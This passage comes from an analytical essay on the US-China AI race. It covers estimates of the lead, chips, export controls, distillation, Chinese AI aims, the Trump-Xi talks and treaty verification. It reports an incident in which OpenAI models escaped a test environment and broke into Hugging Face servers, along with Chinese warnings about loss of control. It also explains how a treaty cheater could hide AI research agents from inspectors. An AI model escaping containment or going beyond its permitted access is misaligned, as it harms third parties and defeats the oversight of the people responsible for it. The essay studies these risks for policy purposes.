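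The attacker would also be bombing a nuclear power's territory for effects that might not last. Bombs destroy chips, but copies of the model and the methods behind it survive elsewhere. Suppose an attack destroys half of a country's chips in the middle of a software-driven explosion. If efficiency doubles in 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume for its first stage, the country could run as many AI researchers as before within 4.5 months. The real delay would probably be longer, because the country would still have fewer chips for experiments.

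The threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent if AI takeoff is very fast or very slow. If the decisive stage lasts three months, a rival may spend all of it detecting the progress and deciding how to respond. If it lasts ten years, the rival has plenty of time but no obvious moment to act, because no single improvement is worth a war. Deterrence works best between these extremes, when progress is slow enough to notice but fast enough to frighten people. Even outside that range, the possibility of sabotage may discourage an open crash programme, which is probably the most the proposal can achieve.

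### A race without a finish line

Anthropic supports an American lead but warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line where one side wins for good. It expects a continuing contest on four fronts: the most capable models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. A country with slightly weaker AI could come out ahead by using it more widely.

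Bauschard asks what counts as a lead in AI. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A better model does not by itself produce drones, which also require minerals, energy, factories and trained soldiers. He thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance when one country's AI can break into weapons systems and the other's can't detect it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise criticizes American policy for being built around "unspecified advantages" that China might gain by reaching AGI first.

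This view is convincing for a gradual takeoff and much less so for a fast one. Factories and alliances matter less if one side can compress decades of research into months, although even then someone has to build what the research produces. The main arguments depend on takeoff speed to different degrees:

| Argument | In a fast takeoff | In a gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| A lead of months could be decisive | Possible, if military uses follow quickly | Very unlikely |
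| An authoritarian state should not dominate | Urgent | Still holds, but rivals have years to respond |
| A lead buys time for safety | Strong, if the leader actually slows down | Weaker, because there is more time anyway |
| AI leadership brings wealth and influence | Minor beside the military stakes | Strong |
| Racing makes developers careless | Strong | Weaker, though commercial pressure remains |
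| A large lead could provoke an attack | Strong | Weaker, because the country behind can catch up |
| Cheating makes agreements unstable | Strong | Weaker, because cheating gains less |

In a fast takeoff, almost everything that makes a lead valuable also makes it dangerous to pursue. In a gradual takeoff, the benefits and dangers of racing are both smaller, and what remains is the familiar case for a strong economy and a military that can deter attack. Neither scenario supports racing without regard for safety, because the winner of a fast takeoff may lose control of its AI and there is too little to gain from hurrying in a gradual one.

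RAND, an American research organisation that has long advised the government on defence, recommended in 2026 that the United States keep its options open. That makes sense when forecasts are decades apart, and it favours measures that help whether takeoff is fast or gradual. These include protecting models and methods from theft, as Christiano urges, and developing better tools for checking what AI companies are doing. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have called for tools to pace automated AI development. Leicht and Singer consider verification essential, though they say the science is at an early stage.

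Keeping options open is hard because some choices are difficult to reverse. The United States can't easily take back chips it has sold to China, nor can a company easily take back a model it has released for anyone to download. A crash programme could convince China that the United States wants domination, and a later offer of cooperation might not change its mind. But if AI research speeds up as sharply as Chan and colleagues think possible, a government that waits until it is sure of the danger to start building its inspection system will probably finish too late.

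## How far ahead the United States is, and what a fast takeoff would do to the lead

Estimates published in 2026 put the American lead at two to nine months. They differ mostly because they measure different things, and partly because the measurements were made on different dates.

### Why the estimates differ

The gap looks smallest in Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The 2.7% comes from rankings in which people choose between two models' answers. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. If the best models score about 1,500, then 2.7% is about 40 points, and people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This margin is narrow, but many models now handle everyday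 requests well, and a preference can't be converted into a lead in months.

The shortest estimate in months comes from Graylin's Asia Society essay, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He says the lead has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, but doesn't explain how he measured it. He adds that in April four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, were Chinese. This is better evidence that Chinese models are cheap than that they are as capable as American ones.

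Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models by how much earlier the American ones reached a similar score. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in December 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The scores are uncertain. The interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, and the best models take about five months to improve by that much.

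The often-quoted figure of four months comes from a different comparison, between open and closed models. Since January 2026, the best open models have been an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The best open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed, so this isn't quite a comparison between countries. At the average pace since 2024, models would take about seven months to gain 8 points, so a gap of only four months suggests that the leading models improved unusually fast in 2026.

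CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre for AI, estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, it was level with models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times DeepSeek's, so on a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 had a 93% chance.

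A company can't tune its model to a test it has never seen, and CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results. CAISI belongs to one of the governments in the race, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's average. Its next estimate of the lag, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), was shorter. CAISI found that this Chinese model, released in June, was six months behind overall, matching GPT-5.2 from December, and four months behind in cyber skills, matching a model from February.

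How far ahead the United States appears can depend heavily on the test. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat the best American models in user ratings of website code, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It scored 1,679 to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, so people should prefer its code about 57% of the time. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* notes that it solved only about 39% of Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2% in British and American government tests of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

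In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert concluded that Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. Mowshowitz was less impressed, noting in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* that the model's unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

The date of an estimate matters too, because the lag grows by a month every month until the next Chinese release. If China releases a leading model every four months, and each is five months behind at release, the lag will swing between five and nine months even if neither country gains on the other. In late October, 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points below the best American model on a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Within a month, Anthropic and OpenAI had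 both released stronger models.

Two more recent estimates are close to CAISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cyber skills. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the overall US lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

| Source | Comparison | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web, on the AI Index | Users' preferences | April 2026 | 2.7% |
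| Graylin | Method not given | Spring 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 months |
| Barry | Open and closed models, cyber only | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Freedom Frequency | Wang's judgement | November 2026 | 6–9 months |

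The best estimate of the United States' lead over China in released models is six or seven months, and four to nine is a reasonable range. The lead is longer on difficult technical work than on everyday requests. These estimates exclude unreleased models, so the true lead is larger if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

### Chips, money, electricity and people

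The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one.

Chinese companies can use more computing power than these figures show, because they also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that foreign data centres give China computing power equal to a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, which could rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Anthropic alone probably had more than a million at the end of 2025.

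China's own chips are far from filling the gap. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

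Investment is also very unequal, though the most quoted comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI, 23 times the $12.4 billion in Chinese AI. These figures leave out state funding and what large companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, between four and five times Alibaba's planned yearly average.

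China is ahead in electricity. Graylin says it adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that this could help it narrow the gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that grid limits, permits and political opposition increasingly constrain new data centres in the United States. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for having too few of them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that the supply of chips had become a binding limit on data centre construction this year.

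The two countries are closer in research talent. About half of the world's AI researchers grew up and studied in China, according to Graylin, and the AI Index found that the movement of AI talent to the United States had fallen by 89%. Wang replies that American companies still attract many Chinese researchers because they offer higher pay and far more computing power. If AI took over the research, human researchers would matter less and chips would matter more.

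### Learning from American models

Chinese companies can make up for some of these disadvantages by distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap this way. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results support the accusation. This may be because American models often refuse to help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about the subject. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly helped Moonshot but was "nothing close to the whole story".

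Graylin answers that companies everywhere distil one another's models, and that Chinese companies are easier to catch because the best American models run on their owners' computers, where the owners can see who is using them and how. He adds that the American company Cursor built a coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Distillation can shorten a lag but can't remove it. Suppose an American company releases a model two months after finishing it, and a Chinese company needs three months to collect the model's answers and train on them. The Chinese company will always be at least five months behind in any skill it gets only by copying.

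### What export controls do

Under American export controls, companies need a government licence to send China chips above certain performance limits. The rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Other controls restrict the machines, software and memory that Chinese companies need to make advanced chips themselves. Somala and Bye think these restrictions will probably keep Huawei from catching up with Nvidia by 2030.

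Smugglers get around the controls. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, with only a tenth of the computing power that ServerNews says Chinese companies are renting abroad this year. Renting was therefore probably the larger gap in the controls.

A new American rule tries to limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for such chips when they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The older controls depended mainly on where a chip went, while the new rule also depends on who uses it. The user is harder to check, because a customer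 can hide behind a subsidiary or a middleman, but a large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks and is difficult to disguise.

Parekh notes that Washington and the American laboratories acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month. He expects the lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also mentions a lag of up to nine months. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips. That would add about six months to Moonshot's lag just before each release, though other Chinese companies would release models in between.

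Controls could work quickly because the world's stock of chips is so new. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grows at the same rate, a country that starts with 10% of it and adds nothing would have 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. China's share would fall more slowly, since Huawei will keep making chips and enforcement will be imperfect.

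The main evidence against the export controls is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones while Washington tightened the rules. Graylin argues that the chip shortage led Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently and gave them a reason to build their own. Both effects are plausible, but China's lag might have been even shorter without the controls. The Chinese government has also limited its companies' supply. Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but Beijing required its companies to get approval, and Graylin cites remarks suggesting that Nvidia had sold none by the spring.

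Even when the two countries' best models are close, one country may be able to run much more AI than the other. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but that the United States would keep a large advantage in total computing power. China did not catch up, and its DeepSeek-V3.2 finished the year nine points behind Gemini 3 Pro. The United States did keep its advantage in computing power, which is a better measure of what export controls have achieved than the gap between the best models.

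How long the controls will last is uncertain. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and consider a middle path more likely than either. Enforcement also relies on companies that lose money by complying. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how lucrative the Chinese market was for Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

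### The same lag at a faster pace

The next table shows how much wider a capability gap a given lag produces when AI improves faster. It compares two rates of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index: 15 points a year, which is close to the recent trend, and 29 points a year, which METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic would imply. It also converts points to time horizons, using the earlier finding that time horizons have doubled with about every four points.

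| Lag | Gap at 15 points a year | Ratio of time horizons | Gap at 29 points a year | Ratio of time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 points | 2.4 | 10 points | 5 |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 3.7 | 14.5 points | 12 |
| 8 months | 10 points | 5.7 | 19 points | 28 |

If the rival is six months behind and AI improves at the slower pace, the rival's AI can finish tasks of about 11 hours when the leader's can finish tasks of 40 hours. At the faster pace, the rival's AI can finish tasks of about three hours. Similarly, if each round of Ord's feedback loop takes six months, the rival is one generation behind, but if AI cuts each round to a month, the rival is six generations behind.

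The table assumes that China speeds up as much as the United States does. If only the United States speeds up, the usual way of measuring the lag will make China look closer than it is. Suppose American AI improves by 29 points a year while Chinese AI, starting six months behind, continues at 15. After a year, the gap has grown from 7.5 points to 21.5. Epoch AI's method would then show a lag of only nine months, because American models passed China's new level nine months earlier. But at its own pace, China would need another 17 months to reach the level American models had attained by the end of that year.

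A full intelligence explosion would have a stronger effect. Suppose the United States has the explosion that Chan and colleagues calculate, in which the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and China follows the same path six months later.

| Months since the United States automated its research | American software efficiency relative to China's |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 times |
| 12 | 5 times |
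| 15 | 14 times |
| 17 | 109 times |

The equation breaks down at 18 months, so the last row is at best a rough guide. In this case the American lead in capability becomes enormous, but the lead in time stays at six months, so China would catch up six months after American software reached its physical limits.

### Automated researchers and unequal chips

China would probably not follow the same path, because it has fewer chips. Parrack argues that as AI improves, an advantage in computing power turns into an advantage in speed and labour, because the chips then run the AI systems doing the research as well as their experiments.

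Jones's growth equation gives a rough size for this effect, since the speed of fully automated research at a given level of software is proportional to C^λ. With λ at 0.6 and nine times the computing power (C):

9^0.6 ≈ 3.7

Progress that took the United States a year would take China about three years and nine months. If duplication were worse, with λ at 0.3, China would need a little under two years.

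But this compares whole countries, and no American company owns all the chips in America. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so each had about as much as all of China. If China combined its chips in one project and the American companies stayed separate, the leading American company might have no advantage in computing power. Parrack lists this as the first objection to his argument.

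Combining the chips of China's AI companies would be difficult. Graylin describes the companies as fierce competitors, and taking their chips would leave their customers without service. But he also says the state can direct these companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake, and an American intelligence explosion would surely count as one. The American government could respond by combining its own companies' chips too.

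Parrack uses the advantage in chips to argue that the United States can slow down and stay ahead. A lead of a few months in software disappears if the leader stops for a few months, but a lead in chips doesn't, as long as export controls hold. This is a good reason to think a short American pause would hurt the United States less than the estimates of the lag suggest. The argument is less convincing for a single company, because its American rivals have just as many chips.

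### Theft and secrecy

China could also eliminate a software lead through theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies them has the finished model. But a thief with a ninth of the chips can run only a ninth as many copies, and the weights alone don't show how to build the next model. A stolen training recipe takes longer to use but stays useful longer, because the thief can apply it to new models. It may also be much easier to steal, since a researcher can remember the main idea.

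Theft helps only temporarily if the thief's research remains slower. Suppose China steals all of a rival's software and methods, but the rival's research goes 3.7 times as fast as China's. Six months later, China will have made the progress its rival made in the first seven weeks, and will be more than four months behind again. China would have to steal repeatedly to keep up.

It might be able to. Graylin cites reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, and an accidental leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He concludes that any advantage based on software is temporary. That conclusion is too strong for a company that guards its methods well, but it fairly describes the industry so far. Ideas also spread through published papers, departing employees and the mere knowledge that something is possible.

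In an intelligence explosion, the leading company would probably publish less research and release fewer models, which would stop distillation. But its secrets would be worth far more to a foreign government, which might take much greater risks to get them.

### When a lead would be decisive, and for how long

A lead is decisive only if the leading country can use it to gain power over its rival before the rival reaches the same level. If China follows the same path six months later, the United States has six months to do this, no matter how large the gap becomes.

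Six months is very little time for a military to put a new AI model into use. Graylin says that certifying a model for the American military's secure systems can take more than 12 months. He also cites reports that the military planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 20 months old. A government in a hurry could skip the certification, but it would then be relying on a barely tested AI to attack a nuclear power. Graylin adds that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and still couldn't dictate to the Soviet Union.

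An advantage in chips could make the lead much longer. Suppose the United States completes an intelligence explosion in 18 months, while China starts six months later and progresses 3.7 times more slowly. China would then reach the same level more than four and a half years after the United States. That would be enough time to build weapons and factories, and the lead could well be decisive. But the explosion would have to happen, export controls would have to hold, China would have to fail to steal the methods, and American companies or their government would have to combine enough chips to have the advantage in practice. China would also have to wait for years without attacking the data centres.

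In a gradual takeoff, a lead of six or seven months would matter about as much as it does today. Whether a lead lasts several years depends more on the difference in chips than on the current difference between the two countries' best models.

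## What China is pursuing and whether the two countries can agree on limits

These calculations assume that China is trying to build the same thing as the leading American laboratories. The Chinese government, the Communist Party's press and the country's AI companies describe aims that differ from one another, though Americans often speak of "China" as one competitor with one goal.

### The government's plans

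China's AI policy mainly aims to get people and businesses to use AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the AI Plus initiative, which supports AI in science, manufacturing, education and health care. The latest five-year plan also makes "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles, a target industry. When the State Council, China's cabinet, set out AI Plus in August 2025, its main numerical targets were for use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The government would probably have chosen different targets if it expected superintelligence to decide the race within a few years.

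This emphasis is partly a response to the chip shortage, as Brookings notes, so it might end if the shortage does. It also has older roots. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places Chinese AI policy in a long tradition of using science to develop the economy and build the state.

Some evidence suggests that China is also pursuing AGI. According to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), Beijing and several provinces began writing AGI into local plans in 2020, and national leaders treat frontier breakthroughs and widespread use as goals that support each other. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. But ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the new five-year plan lists the term separately from general-purpose large models, which makes it hard to read the term there as meaning only general-purpose AI.

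The Chinese government therefore probably does want AGI eventually, but its published plans don't show that it is hurrying to get there first. Those plans wouldn't reveal a secret programme, though, and policy could change quickly. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese leaders have moved back and forth between promoting AI and controlling it, depending on how strong they think China's technology and economy are. A sudden American advance could push them to start racing for AGI.

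### The companies' ambitions

Several Chinese laboratories now say openly that they want AI to improve itself. In March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, told policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*). In July, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), announced a new AGI research plan in a letter to staff (TechNode, 2026, *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research*). By November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI, while warning that it would make human oversight harder (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*).

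Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, by researchers from leading universities and technology companies, describes a five-stage path to AI that improves itself, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

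These statements of intent are much weaker evidence than METR's measurements at Anthropic. The Chinese idea of self-improvement also differs from the American one. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese scientists mostly expect human-level AI to need experience of the physical world, and doubts that Beijing would rush to build a purely software-based superintelligence even if it decided to race. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

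Chinese companies could still set off an intelligence explosion without the government deciding to pursue one. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does, and describes price wars that destroy profits across the industry. Companies under this pressure have their own reasons to automate their research. The government has the legal power to stop them, but it would first have to recognise the danger.

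ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what Beijing might do when a Chinese company builds a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Officials could let the company release it, give ministries and trusted companies access first, or keep it inside laboratories and ministries. If they kept it secret, Americans would underestimate China's progress, and any agreement on limits would become harder to verify.

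### A warning in the Party's journal

On 16 November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay signed Qing Yuan, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. It warns that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

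Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. But according to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and some people may regard the warning as the journal's own view, not a change in policy. The stronger translation seems right, because Qing has already described advanced AI agents that keep evolving by themselves. The doubt about policy is reasonable, though, because Qing credits Xi Jinping with four principles of AI governance but not with the warning.

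The warning is also only one sentence in a long essay that discusses deepfakes, cyberattacks and poor countries' lack of computing power at greater length. Qing wants firm safety limits and permanent human control but doesn't propose slowing down. Qing blames unnamed countries' export controls for the loss of trust that makes cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment difficult, and says countries should build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as public health and disaster relief.

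In July, *Qiushi*'s website also published *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026). The article discussed an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong said that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk, but insisted that refusing to develop AI was not the answer and blamed America's market-led policy for the incident. The website repeated Qing's warning on 27 November, which suggests that the editors had published it deliberately.

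An agreement is possible only if both governments see the danger, so the essay is encouraging. The proposed order of work is much less encouraging, because if AI research could speed up dramatically in 2027, there may not be time to start with disaster relief and reach the dangerous subjects later. Qing also notes that international negotiations over technical standards often take years.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

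Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Before they met again in Washington on 24 September, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*). At the meeting, however, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new restrictions (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*).

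Two days later, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. Washington also announced a regular dialogue on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

The channel could help in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. If an American company's AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake the attack for an American government operation, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds. Within days, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

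Trump's tone had changed by November. The day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent elaborated that AI should never carry out a major military action by itself (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

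China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes its statement that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
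| Washington, September | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | An incident channel; Xi urged human control | Both governments announced the channel |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails"; humans involved in all military decisions that use AI | AI should stay under human control | Only the general principle, in China's record |

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding would go further than the 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But even a written promise about military decisions would not restrict AI research, so an intelligence explosion could still happen entirely inside a company that had no weapons.

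### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed proposal for limiting AI research itself. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Under the plan, the two governments reach a deal in 2029 that bans runaway intelligence explosions, with inspections to check compliance. From 2030 to 2035, developers may build AI only up to the level of the top human experts. They then pause until 2040 while researchers work on making more powerful systems safe. Countries share information about their AI research so that each can enforce the rules. *Executive summary*, a reader's account of the plan, describes it as basically an arms control deal that lets alignment research continue.

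Plan A would hardly feel like a pause, since only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo.

The schedule already looks too slow by the group's own estimate. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, two years before the imagined deal. They now want the whole industry to pause, and then governments to reach an international agreement.

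### Counting chips and checking what they do

Chips are the natural thing for a treaty to limit, and *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* interprets Plan A as an argument for a treaty on computing power in place of voluntary promises from laboratories. A few factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is still in the data centre its owner reported. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. With their cooling, 100,000 Nvidia H100s use more than 100,000 American homes do.

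Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, and the developer keeps a record of the whole run. An inspector repeats a random sample of the training stretches and checks that each leads from one snapshot to the next. If a developer had faked 5% of the record, repeating 60 stretches would reveal it about 95% of the time.

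The inspector can also compare the records with how much computing the site could have done. If 100,000 H100s could have completed 10^26 operations in a month but the records account for only 6 × 10^25, the owner has to explain what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

Cheating would be easiest with chips that inspectors had never counted, particularly those that companies bought before the treaty or smuggled. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about as much power as a large factory, so inspectors could easily miss it. At first, though, a run of 10^26 operations there would take more than nine months.

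### Why better software makes limits harder to enforce

A limit on training operations becomes less effective as training methods improve. The table shows how long the hidden site would need to match a model that took 10^26 operations to train when the treaty began, assuming that efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate.

| Years after the treaty begins | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 H100s |
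|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 9.5 months |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 7 weeks |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days |

Governments could lower the limit every year. But after three years it would be about 5 × 10^23 operations, not much more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and inspectors would have to watch many more sites. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly if the treaty restricted research. But in the intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues calculate, efficiency would rise about 75-fold in the first 15 months, and the limit would have to fall just as quickly.

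An intelligence explosion could also start without a conspicuous training run, if AI agents did research using chips that inspectors had already counted. According to Chan and colleagues, as of August 2026 Anthropic's AI was completing 26% of the company's internal AI research with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. From outside the data centre, an agent designing a better training method looks much like one writing software for a customer. If a company ran a million agents for customers and secretly moved 1% of them to AI research, it would gain 10,000 researchers.

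To catch this kind of cheating, inspectors would have to see what the agents were working on, which would expose trade secrets and perhaps military ones. Plan A's information sharing would help, but a cheater could share its ordinary discoveries and keep the best one secret.

Another difficulty with Plan A is that it allows AI as good as the top human experts. Such AI could probably do nearly all AI research, so a government that broke the agreement could start an intelligence explosion immediately. A lower limit would give the other side more warning but sacrifice more of AI's benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, openly accepts that loss. It also acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead and that inspections might leak sensitive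 information.

Counting chips would still help a great deal. In Jones's equation, with λ at 0.6, a hidden project with 1% as many chips as a legal one would do automated research about 16 times more slowly if both had the same level of software. This is one advantage of letting the legal data centres keep running, as Plan A does, because a small hidden project would have no stronger competitor if a treaty shut those centres down.

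A faster takeoff leaves inspectors less time to detect a secret programme. Suppose they visit every three months and have an even chance of noticing the programme each time. If it needs 18 months to pull far ahead, they can visit six times and have a 98% chance of detecting it. If it needs only six months, they can visit twice and have a 75% chance.

### Would either side comply?

Some observers doubt that the two countries would get as far as inspections. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem, which lets both governments support safety while asking only the other to change. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China isn't yet frightened enough. Trump's remarks in September suggest that he wasn't either. Either government could also order a company to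 hide research in the name of national security, and each knows the other could.

Arms control offers a partial precedent for limits between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do, yet they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty. They did not have to rely on trust because each side's inspectors could count the other's missiles and watch their destruction.

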